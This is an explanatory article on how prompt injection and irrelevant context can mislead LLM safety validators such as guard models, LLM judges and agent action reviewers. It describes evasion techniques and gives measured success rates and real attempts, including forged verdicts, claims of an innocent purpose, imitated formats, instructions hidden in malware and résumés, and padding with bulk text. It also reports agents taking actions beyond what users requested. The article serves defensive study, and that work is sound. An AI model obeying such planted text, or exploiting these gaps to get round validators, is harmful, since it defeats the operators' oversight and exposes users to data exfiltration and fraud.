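# Prompt injection and context contamination in LLM safety validators

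## What a safety validator does and why text can mislead it

A safety validator is a language model whose verdict decides whether a piece of content or an action may go ahead. Operators of chatbots and AI agents run validators alongside the model that does the main work. A validator may stop a request for weapon designs before it reaches a chatbot, or stop an agent from deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. It reads a written policy, the message or action it must judge, and usually some context, such as the earlier conversation, a web page or the output of a program. Outsiders wrote much of that text, and some of them want a particular verdict. The validator receives the rules and the evidence as one stretch of text, and either can change its verdict.

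### Guard models, LLM judges and action reviewers

A guard model is a validator trained mainly to classify messages or answers as safe or unsafe. It can check what users send before the main model receives it, or check each answer before the user sees it. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, does both. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe training the smallest Llama 2 model on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by an in-house team. Changing the wording of the instructions is enough to switch Llama Guard from checking users' messages to checking answers.

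An LLM judge needs no training of its own, because a developer prompts a general-purpose model to grade content against written criteria. Inan and colleagues used GPT-4 this way as a baseline. A judge can fill either of a guard model's positions. It can also be used outside conversations, for instance to score job applications.

An action reviewer approves or denies an agent's tool calls before they run. An agent is a model that works through a task by requesting actions from programs. Each request is a tool call, and the text that the program returns is a tool result. Some developers already build such reviewers into their agents. A reviewer's mistake can do more harm than a mistake about a chat message, since a deleted database or a sent payment may be impossible to undo. The reviewer may also need access to what the agent has been reading, which can include web pages and emails by strangers.

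### One input made of many texts

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Later models take far more, but a long conversation may still exceed their limit. A language model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Llama Guard's vocabulary holds "safe" and "unsafe" as single tokens, so the first token it produces is its verdict, and the probability of that token serves as a score.

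Chat models receive their input in blocks labelled by role. The system block contains the operator's standing instructions, the user block contains what the person typed, and the tool block contains tool results. The labels are tokens that the software inserts around each block. Training teaches the model to treat the blocks differently, but the same network processes them all as one sequence of tokens.

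A validator's developer writes a template that assembles its input. Llama Guard's template has four parts: the policy, as a numbered list of categories describing what is and is not allowed; a statement of whether to judge the user or the agent; the conversation; and the required output format. Plain-text markers show where the policy and the conversation begin and end. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent answers that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The question is labeled safe, and the answer is labeled unsafe as criminal planning. A validator that read only the answer would lack information it needs, because "steal one" has no clear object without the question.

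The policy is also text, and Inan and colleagues deliberately made the verdict sensitive to it. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct label to "safe". The model thereby learned that the same message can pass or fail depending on words elsewhere in its input, which lets an operator supply a new policy without retraining. The training is meant to make the verdict depend on the policy block, but nothing in the network's architecture prevents other text in the input from affecting the verdict too.

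### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Call the policy $p$, the content under review $x$, and the rest of the context $c$. (Context in the full sense means everything the validator reads apart from $x$. The policy gets its own letter because it is the part that ought to govern the verdict.) The validator produces a score, and the system blocks when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$s = f(p, c, x), \qquad \text{block if } s \ge \tau.$$

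The developer intends the three inputs in the formula to have separate roles. But the model computes a function $g$ of a single token sequence, which the template $T$ assembles from those inputs, so $f(p, c, x) = g(T(p, c, x))$. Only the labels and markers that $T$ puts in the sequence distinguish the three inputs.

Two rates describe how often the verdict is wrong. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that the validator lets through; the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Take an invented day with 1,000 messages:

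| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The FNR is 5/50, or 10%, and the FPR is 19/950, or 2%. Despite the low FPR, 19 of the 64 blocked messages were harmless, because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones. Some validators do not allow this adjustment. Inan and colleagues could not calculate a score-based measure for GPT-4 because it returned a verdict without a probability.

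Suppose stray text in the context lowers the scores a little, and ten more harmful messages fall below the threshold. The FNR triples to 30%, but overall accuracy falls only from 97.6% to 96.6%, so an operator who watches only accuracy would probably not notice the change. Text can also raise the scores and make a validator block harmless work.

### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from what its operator asked. The earliest report in the record concerned classification, which is what validators do. Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it found the weakness in classification tasks on a GPT-3 model and wrote to OpenAI about it on 3 May 2022. The company made this account public that September.

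The term "prompt injection" spread through the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He proposed it on 12 September 2022 and later credited a Twitter user with coining it four months earlier (Willison, 2025). The post discussed examples in which a line inside a text to be translated had replaced the translation task with another. Willison explained that this was possible because developers built prompts by appending whatever the user had typed to their own instruction.

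Willison compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website that builds a database query by pasting a visitor's entry into a line of code can run any commands the entry contains. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the entry to the database separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would separate instructions from input in the same way, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the then-current architecture.

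On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He grants that the two attacks look alike because in both, an outsider supplies data and the system acts on it as an instruction. But a database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Defences that mark some text as data, or train a model to prioritise instructions, try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

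He replaces the SQL comparison with the "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so engineers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. In his example, a recruiter's model is in effect an LLM judge that scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV that asks for approval. A validator's privilege is the power to approve. A validator that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" cannot leak a mailbox, as an injected assistant might, but the attacker only needs it to give the wrong answer.

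"Never fully" is a forecast, and "no distinction" describes how engineers build models rather than how models behave after training. The behaviour is open to measurement. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, built a set of 9,160 test items for it. Each item has a task, some data, and a small extra request called a probe. In one item the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The researchers ran every item twice. With the probe in the instruction slot, the model should answer it, and the word "murder" should appear. With the probe in the data slot, the model should treat the question as more text to classify, and the word should stay away. If $y^I_i$ and $y^D_i$ are the two outputs for item $i$ and $w_i$ is the telltale word, the separation score is

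$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\#\{i : w_i \in y^I_i \text{ and } w_i \notin y^D_i\}}{\#\{i : w_i \in y^I_i\}}.$$

A model that joined the two slots into one text would score zero, apart from chance variation, and a model that never acted on data would score one. No model in the study reached a high score, not even GPT-4, whose template explicitly forbade it to follow anything in the data block. Changing the prompt wording and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. This failure can happen without an attacker. In another demonstration, a model instructed only to summarise emails sent a reply because a friendly message about a team event included a request to confirm receipt.

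The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current model makes this mistake. *ASIDE* (2025) observes that existing architectures still have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and proposes an architecture that has one.

Trained models appear to rely instead on a learned estimate of who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports a way to measure this estimate. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states) to recover the label. Because only the label varied, the probes could not rely on style. When applied to injected text, the probes showed that the model represented the text as the role it imitated, with that role's privileges. Style, position and a plain statement about who is speaking could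 all contribute. The labels therefore have some influence, but they compete with cues that an outsider controls. The obvious worry for a validator is that it will treat a message that sounds like policy as actual policy.

### A guard that reads the same text

Five days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* against using a second model to detect injected text. His favourite counterexample was a text that addressed both the model doing the work and the detector, and led the detector to report that no injection had taken place. He also expected false positives, since a filter against injections would refuse to translate a blog post about injections. He held that a defence which works 99% of the time fails against people who search for the remaining 1%.

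One example from 2022 shows that a detector can fail, but not how often. Willison acknowledged that a 95% effective defence might be enough for some applications. The objection is strongest where attackers can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once.

In early 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker doesn't need to be the person typing, because the text arrives through a document, a web page or a tool result. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using local pages to avoid exposing other users, and on their own applications, but gave no success rates. Their discussion of defences has more lasting relevance to validators because it raises a dilemma. A filter that reads retrieved text can be misled in the same way as the model it protects. A simpler model that isn't trained to follow instructions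 would be harder to command, but it might miss encoded content. They also considered a supervising model that never reads the incoming text. It could catch a scam from the output alone but could hardly tell that a summary misstates its source, and opening the source to check would expose it to the same risk as the filter.

Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard that December. The last limitation they list is that their model, being a language model, "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" that alter or bypass its intended use. They don't estimate how often this happens.

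### Two ways to a wrong verdict

A validator can go wrong by obeying a command in hostile text it is reviewing, or by mistaking a sentence in that text for part of the policy or a note from the operator. In either case, it has stopped doing the task the operator set.

A validator can also keep to its task but give weight to irrelevant text. For example, a harmful request may score lower after a long, friendly conversation than it would on its own. This is context contamination, a change in the verdict caused by surrounding text that should not affect it, whether or not anyone intended the change. In the notation above, $f(p, c, x)$ and $f(p, c', x)$ fall on different sides of $\tau$, although $c$ and $c'$ differ only in irrelevant text. Deciding what is irrelevant takes judgement. The question about the tiger was relevant, though a remark about the weather would not have been. *Prompt Injection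 as an Emerging Threat* (2025) uses the similar phrase "contextual contamination" more narrowly, for a class of attack that adds irrelevant or misleading text to distract a model.

The two failures can overlap. If an attacker learns that a certain kind of harmless-looking background lowers the score, they can supply it on purpose. A filter that searches the input for commands will miss this background because it contains no commands.

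## Listing what the validator reads and who can write it

Planted commands and irrelevant background both reach a validator through its input, so anyone who builds or evaluates one should start by listing what that input contains. For each field, the list should say who can write it, whether its label proves who wrote it, and whether the validator needs it to reach a verdict. The answers come from the code that assembles the input. The template's headings are unreliable because text from several writers often sits under one heading.

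### An invoice query and a folder

Imagine an office assistant, an agent that reads a company's emails from suppliers. A clerk asks it to answer one supplier's query about an unpaid invoice. The assistant searches the mailbox, reads several emails and looks through the shared drive. It then requests a tool call that would send a folder of contracts to an address outside the company. An action reviewer must approve or deny the call under a policy that lets files leave the company only when the user asks for that. If the developer passed the reviewer everything available, the inventory would look like this:

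| Field | In the example | Who can write it | Does the label prove the writer? | Does the verdict need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule about files leaving the company | The operator, and anyone who can edit the rules | Only if outsiders cannot edit its source file | Yes |
| User messages | The request to answer the query | The clerk, and the author of anything the clerk pastes | No | Yes, to know what the clerk permitted |
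| Earlier assistant text | A remark that the supplier needs the folder | The assistant, after reading the emails; any program that edits the history | No | Rarely |
| Tool call and arguments | "Send", the folder, the outside address | The assistant, which may have copied the address from an email | It proves who made the call, but not where the values came from | Yes, this is the content under review |
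| Tool results | The supplier's emails | Anyone who can email the company | It proves which program returned the text, but not who wrote it | Sometimes |
| Retrieved documents | A payment procedure on the shared drive | Everyone with editing rights | Only if the drive records who made each edit | Only if the policy refers to it |
| Memory | A note from an earlier task about this supplier | The assistant, from whatever it read then | No | Only if it records a decision by the clerk |
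| File names and other metadata | The folder's name and sharing status | Whoever named the folder; the drive software for the status | It varies by item | Yes for the status; the name is weak evidence |

The reviewer can settle this case from the policy, the clerk's message and the call. The clerk asked for an answer, but the call would send a folder, so the reviewer can deny it without knowing whether the folder was requested in an email or the assistant came up with the idea itself. A vaguer request, such as "send them whatever they need", would be harder to judge because its scope would depend on the supplier's email. The reviewer would have to read the email or rule that the request was too vague to count as permission.

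Anthropic chose the stricter reading for its coding agent, Claude Code, which has an "auto mode" where a language model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans start in this mode from 14 August. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a shared project's history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

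A tool call needs a finer inventory than a message, because one call can combine values from several writers. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives each slot in a call a single permitted source: the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's own definition, or the runtime environment, which includes tool results and files. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named code repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the spreadsheet but may not supply the repository's name. Otherwise, the agent could use the wrong name, either because an attacker hid it in a PDF or because the agent mistook a table header for the name. Under this rule, the office assistant could take an invoice number from the supplier's email, but not the address that receives the folder.

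Zheng and colleagues replayed events from four public benchmarks through a program that enforces these rules, and it made no unsafe acceptances in 3,746 security-sensitive events. When they merged the four sources into one trusted context, the program accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. This program was bound to fail without source labels because its rules depend on them, so the 94% does not predict how often a language model would err. The first result also depends on the labels being correct, and the researchers leave attacks on the labelling to future work.

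### Labels that cover other people's text

Role labels record how text entered a conversation, which often doesn't show who wrote it. In the format described in Anthropic's developer guide *Handle tool calls*, a tool's result is returned in a message with the role "user", and a marker inside the message identifies the block as a tool result. If a validator's template copied only the roles and the text, it would drop that marker, and the supplier's email would appear as the clerk's own words. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for recording what enters each part of a prompt, which would suit an inventory. The notation's "user" role covers external input, observations and tool results, although the notation also has a "tool" role for structured results.

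Even a message the clerk did send may contain someone else's words, since people paste emails into chat windows. Zheng and colleagues label text by its position, so a user message normally counts as the user's intent. They treat pasted documents as ambiguous, and their prototype does not let that text fill any slot that confers authority, such as a destination or an approval.

The "assistant" label doesn't prove that the model wrote a message, either. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service doesn't keep conversation history by default, so the developer's program sends the whole history with each request. The program can write the earlier assistant messages itself, which means a validator that accepts a history from outside can receive a forged one. With recent models, the program can also insert a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority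 as the opening one. A developer who put text from a supplier's email there by mistake would give the supplier the operator's authority.

The policy can have more writers than its owner expects. Anthropic supplies default rules for Claude Code's reviewer, and an organisation's administrators and individual developers can add their own. A developer's exception can override some of the organisation's blocking rules, but not the unconditional ones. The reviewer ignores rule settings inside a project's folder, because a project from elsewhere could otherwise include its own exceptions. But it reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent, so anyone who can edit a project's copy can add text that the reviewer will read. A set-up command also drafts policy entries from the project's files, including its README, and the developer accepts or discards the draft as a whole.

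Somebody chooses each file name, so it can mislead the validator. By default, Claude Code's reviewer treats any server with "prod" in its name as a sensitive production system. That errs towards caution, but a reassuring name can make a reviewer too lenient, since a folder named "Price lists" may hold contracts. Facts that the operator's own software looks up are better evidence. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and it reports new files even if the project's configuration says to hide them. The reviewer also trusts the remote repositories that the project had when the session began, but not any that the agent adds later. An office reviewer could likewise trust supplier addresses that the company had on file before the task, and distrust any that the assistant saved after reading the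 emails.

Developers can also have a script attach a note to a tool's result, and Claude Code's reviewer reads that note as "application-provided context". If the script copied a sentence from a supplier's email into the note, the reviewer would read that sentence as application-provided context too.

A model may not give accurate labels enough weight, though they are still worth having. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) set 450 tasks for agents built on several open-weight model families. They changed only the authority of a statement's source, not its content or position. The trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in 5.4% of the cases they class as competing and 1.7% of those they class as supporting. So small a difference could mean that the models ignored the statement in both versions or followed it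 in both, but the researchers also found that untrusted evidence still influenced the agents' actions. They did not test validators.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent, called the orchestrator, can delegate part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. Suppose the office assistant has read the supplier's email and now instructs a mail subagent to send the folder. The subagent receives this instruction as its user message, and a reviewer that watches the subagent sees it under the same label. The reviewer doesn't see the clerk's actual request, so the subagent appears to be doing what a user asked.

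Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how delegated tasks look fully authorised inside a subagent. This problem is worse where a specific request from the user can override a block, as it can for some of Claude Code's rules, because the orchestrator's instruction may be just as specific.

Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer when the agent delegates the task, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's choice, and the reviewer can refuse the handoff. In the office example, the reviewer would compare the instruction to send the folder with the clerk's request for an answer, and find that the request didn't permit it.

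A task that was harmless when it was delegated can still go wrong if the subagent reads a web page or an email that redirects it. Claude Code applies the same rules to each of the subagent's actions as it does to the orchestrator's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its history of actions and its final report before the orchestrator reads the report. If the reviewer finds a problem, it adds a security warning to the top of the report, which the orchestrator still receives. This check cannot undo the subagent's actions, and the orchestrator may still read hostile text. Anthropic reports error rates for the reviewer as a whole but not for the handoff checks alone.

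Provenance can also be lost within a single agent's session. Claude Code leaves tool results out of the reviewer's input to keep hostile text away from it. If an action then names a job the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. A user may also tell the agent to wait for her review before deploying anything, and the reviewer finds that limit by rereading the conversation. In a long session, software that shortens the conversation to fit the context window may remove her message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

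### What an attacker may want and know

An inventory shows where outsiders can write, and a threat model adds what they want and how much they know. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for a comparison of eight systems, including Jev, a commercial judge that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of text. The attacker controls part of the material the judge reads, such as an email, web page or tool result, but cannot change the questions, criteria or thresholds.

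The attacker's simplest goal is evasion, which means adding text so that the judge passes content it would otherwise block. In the office example, the folder goes out. If the judge chooses among several actions, the attacker may want it to choose a particular one. Li and colleagues call this targeted misrouting. For example, a supplier might want its query to go straight to the payments team instead of to the clerk.

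Some systems send low-confidence verdicts to a person, and an attacker can try to bypass that safeguard by making the judge confident in a wrong verdict. Li and colleagues count a case in this category if the verdict moves towards approval while the judge reports a confidence of at least 0.7. They include cases that move only from "block" to "review", because the person then sees an ordinary item that isn't marked as doubtful.

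An attacker can also target the human reviewers behind the judge by sending them so much harmless traffic that they have little attention left for harmful cases. Li and colleagues probe this goal but do not pursue it. A study that Anthropic commissioned gives some reason to take it seriously. Its 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the study to argue for its automated reviewer.

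The least informed attacker sees only the judge's decisions. Li and colleagues think it realistic to assume by default that the attacker also knows the judge's questions, because Jev's vendor publishes a recommended set. The best-equipped attacker buys access to the judge and refines text against it in private, which is cheap at $0.042 per million input tokens.

The supplier in the example may see only whether the folder arrives. But Claude Code's users can print its default rules, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* directs developers to an open-source reviewer policy for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anyone can run Llama Guard on their own hardware. A developer who relies on a public product should therefore assume that attackers know its rules and can practise against it. The developer should also check that outsiders cannot write the policy. If they can alter it through a project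 file or a drafted rule, the attacker is stronger than the one in this threat model.

### Text and actions that the validator never reads

The inventory should also record what the protected model reads and the validator does not. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that guard models often accept much shorter inputs than the models they protect, which leaves gaps in what the guard checks. An operator can require the guard to read all of a text before treating it as approved. The guard may also accept fewer formats. If a tool result contains an image, such as a scanned invoice, the main model might be able to read it when a text-only guard cannot.

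A check can also be in the wrong place. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool checks run only on the tools the developer attaches them to. In the office, an input check would run on the clerk's harmless request and an output check on a polite reply, but neither would cover the step in between, when the folder left. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect. For cybersecurity work, it also advises giving the reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

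Claude Code takes some actions without sending them to its reviewer, including most file reads and most edits inside the project folder. A user's standing permission for a narrow command also takes effect before the reviewer runs, so a destructive option the user did not foresee can run without review. A setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer instead, which adds some delay. In the optional Code Mode, the reviewer reads the agent's code once before it runs, but not the tool calls the code makes.

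An approval is useful only if the text the reviewer reads shows what will run. Claude Code can deny an action if another program changes it after the review. Its reviewer also blocks a forced folder deletion when the target is a variable whose value does not appear in that text, because the folder cannot be identified. The office reviewer would have the same problem if the call identified the folder only by an internal number and the drive software did not supply the folder's contents and sharing status.

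## Text written to change the validator's verdict

Text that outsiders write to sway a validator takes five main forms: instructions addressed to the validator, imitations of its input format, forged verdicts and claims of authority, claims of an innocent purpose, and large amounts of irrelevant text. Security teams have found examples of all five outside laboratories. Their reports mostly document attempts rather than successes, but text that changed a deployed validator's verdict would also be harder to find than text that failed.

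### Attempts in the wild

In early June 2025, a user in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished piece of malware to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how the code included instructions for any AI model analysing it to abandon that task and report a clean result. The researchers tested the code on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis.

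Malware authors have kept trying to change validators' verdicts. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces 84 samples from four malware families, collected by Cisco's Talos research group between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment for AI readers that describes a harmless function found nowhere in the code. Over the next 15 months, at least four other actors copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts. In Talos's laboratory tests, the best techniques turned the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, but this figure doesn't show how often malware got past a company's defences.

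In December 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported a scam page that advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. *Fooling AI Agents*, the team's March 2026 article, counts 24 attempts on the page to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. The team knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker, although the article's heading calls this one a bypass.

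Some job seekers also put instructions to hiring models in their résumés. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, by Akdemir and Levy of the job site Indeed, describes real examples from résumés on the site, all hidden from human recruiters in tiny white text. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study that found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. It also mentions 18 academic manuscripts containing text addressed to AI peer reviewers, and a Connecticut plaintiff who was sanctioned after hiding such text in a court filing.

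These counts don't show how many of the texts worked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) studied injections on public websites and found that smaller models complied at most 8% of the time when they received pages as plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure.

### A comparison of eight judges

Li and colleagues tested all five classes under controlled conditions. Besides Jev, they used five LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. They also used two trained classifiers, the guard model Llama Guard 3 and the injection detector Prompt Guard 2. The four tasks were moderating users' requests, detecting injections in tool results, choosing between the user's task and an attacker's action, and detecting phishing emails. Each condition had 100 cases, and every judge in a comparison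 received the same added text.

Their attack success rate (ASR) leaves out the harmful cases that a judge misses anyway. If $F$ is the set of harmful cases that the judge flags without an attack, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i \in F : \text{the judge passes } i \text{ once the text is added}\}}{\#F}.$$

An operator cares more about the false negative rate than the attack success rate (ASR). If the validator misses a fraction $m$ of unsafe cases without an attack, and still misses those cases under attack, its false negative rate rises to $m + (1-m)\,\text{ASR}$.

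The researchers also sent each judge the same inputs again with nothing added. On moderation, the LLM judges chose a different action in 4.8% to 8.6% of comparisons, and Jev did so in 1%. An attack that appears to change a few per cent of an LLM judge's decisions may therefore have had no effect.

### Commands and imitated formats

An instruction addressed to the validator interferes with the judging task itself, but current judges mostly resist plain instructions. On moderation, direct instructions and self-justifying statements, such as a claim to be a researcher, got at most 6% of any judge's blocked requests through. A bare order to disregard the question got none through. Li and colleagues call the 6% on GPT-6 Astra small but real because its confidence interval excludes zero. But that judge changed 7.5% of its actions on repeated inputs, so noise could explain the result.

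Some cheaper models from 2025 were much easier to command. Akdemir and Levy ran 1,200 tests, one for each combination of ten hostile texts, five OpenAI models and 24 prompt setups. The models labeled how well a résumé met each of an employer's criteria, and an attack counted as successful if it made "no evidence" labels significantly rarer. Attacks succeeded in 0.8% of tests on o4-mini, 9.6% on GPT-4.1 and 52.1% on GPT-4.1 mini. The measure doesn't show whether any candidate would have been hired.

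Text that addresses an AI or states what the reviewer's answer should be is a sign of an attempt to change the verdict, especially where a human reader would have no use for it. Concealment is another sign, because honest writers rarely shrink text until it is invisible. A search for suspicious phrases could miss such text. The scam page, for example, encoded some of its text and used a script to assemble some of it after the page had loaded. Fetterman's argument that such text in malware is always detectable, because it has to be plaintext, therefore doesn't apply to every kind of content. A match also doesn't prove hostility, since Unit 42 began its own article with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the examples below.

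Text that imitates the input format blurs the boundary between the policy, the content and the answer. Hostile text can also lead a guard to grade the wrong passage. The scam page included characters meant to close one data structure and open another in which the advertisement was already approved. Jev accepts structured data, so Li and colleagues tested five forgeries of that structure on moderation. None got a request past Jev, while the same forgeries succeeded at most 9% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Two of them raised Jev's estimated probability of a jailbreak attempt, by 0.15 and 0.10.

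A defender would see role labels, field names or closing markers in a slot that should hold only somebody's words. Ordinary software can check for these because the code that assembles the input also defines its fields.

### Forged verdicts and claims of authority

A forged verdict is text that arrives with the content and imitates the result of an earlier check. It leaves the validator's task unchanged but adds false evidence, which the validator may give weight. On moderation, forged verdicts got no blocked requests past Jev and between 2% and 9% of them past the LLM judges.

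On phishing, the same kind of text worked much better. Jev passed 19% of the emails it had previously flagged when one forged moderation result was added, 24% with another, and 29% with both. Jev had flagged only 62 of the 100 phishing emails, so the last figure is uncertain (95% interval 18% to 40%). By the formula above, adding both forged results would raise Jev's false negative rate from 38% to about 56%. GPT-6 Astra passed 33% of the phishing emails it had flagged and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28%, but the GLM judges passed only 8% to 11%.

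The forgeries that worked on Jev stated a conclusion about the email. For fields that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, the rate stayed at 3% to 5%. Claimed authority may still strengthen a conclusion stated in the same text. In the résumé tests, an order to ignore the instructions, followed by a glowing assessment, worked 17% of the time. A version that added an endorsement from the company's chief executive worked 47% of the time, although its wording also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues also cite a separate study, *JevAdvBench*, in which an unverified opinion containing no command changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions.

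The visible sign is that the material submitted for validation already contains a verdict. If an earlier check ran, the operator's own systems should have a record of it, so a claimed approval with no matching record is suspicious.

### A stated innocent purpose

A stated purpose changes the validator's estimate of intent and likely harm. The text with the strongest effect on moderation appeared to work this way. Li and colleagues left each harmful request unchanged and added a sentence that gave a teaching purpose and asked only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. The added sentence got through 56% of the requests GPT-6 Astra had blocked, but only 9% of those Jev had blocked.

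A follow-up experiment separated the two parts of the sentence. The table shows the share of blocked requests that passed:

| Added text | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching purpose only | 0% | 6% | 5% | 0–1% |
| Request for a general explanation only | 0% | 56% | 57% | 32–55% |
| Both | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–26% |

The stated purpose had almost no effect by itself. On the LLM judges, the request for an explanation produced the entire effect, and adding the purpose weakened it on the GLM models. The researchers suggest that mentioning training material may mark the topic as harmful. Jev's verdict changed only when both the purpose and the request were present.

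A pass may be correct here, because the message now asks about motives instead of methods, and a general answer might do little harm. The LLM judges may have assessed the answer the message asked for, while Jev assessed the harmful request inside it. Whether the pass was an error depends on what the main model would have written next, which the researchers didn't measure.

Jev also resisted by only a narrow margin. The request for an explanation lowered its average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, close to the threshold of 2.0 at which the policy turns a review into a block. However, Jev's verdicts on all seven requests that passed under the full sentence were low-confidence, so an operator who sends such verdicts to a person would have caught them.

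Adding one sentence that called the email a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught, which would raise its false negative rate from 48% to about 80%. Llama Guard 3 never changed its answer on repeated phishing inputs, so noise doesn't explain the result. The same sentence had no effect on Jev and got between 0% and 28% of flagged emails past the LLM judges. On the injection task, it raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues think this happened because a model trained to find injections treats a remark about the input as a sign of one.

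This class is the hardest to spot because honest people also explain their purposes. A statement in the content about the content's own status is suspect when nothing outside the content confirms it. A company that runs phishing drills, for example, can check a claim that an email was part of a drill against its own list of the training emails it sent. Reassurance can also make a validator flag more harmless requests. When the researchers added a sentence admitting that a request might sound alarming but promising that it was legitimate, the GLM judges flagged 19% to 31% of harmless requests, up from 9% to 12%.

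### Irrelevant bulk and missing verdicts

Irrelevant text makes harmful content harder for a validator to find, because the harmful part becomes a tiny share of the input or falls outside the part that the model reads. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that phishers have hidden a sportswear newsletter, and in one case a whole romance novel, in the code of their emails. An engineer at Sublime Security, which found the emails, told the outlet, "We did not see it work".

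Li and colleagues added between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens of harmless text to requests, and at most 5% of previously blocked requests passed. They consider this inconclusive because extra text should matter most for borderline requests, and the requests they chose as borderline were further from Jev's threshold than their ordinary ones.

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) tested seven unnamed models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts from its platform. The models detected nearly all of the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, which often contained large bundles of legitimate library code. Some files exceeded the context window, but Cloudflare says detection also fell when the whole file fit. The small and large files were different scripts, so something other than size may explain part of the gap.

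The company began the tests after finding real scripts that contained thousands of lines of safety claims addressed to AI auditors. Its researchers put similar comments into the 100 scripts. As few as 20 comments reduced one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Across all the models, average detection fell from 67% to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, and rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size may explain some of that pattern, because comments are most likely to fall below 1% in the largest files, which the models usually missed anyway. The 99% rate still suggests that heavy repetition makes the attack easier to detect.

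An operator can check an input for excess text before any model reads it. The signs are a message much longer than its visible part, a script far larger than its function requires, or an input that exceeds the validator's limit.

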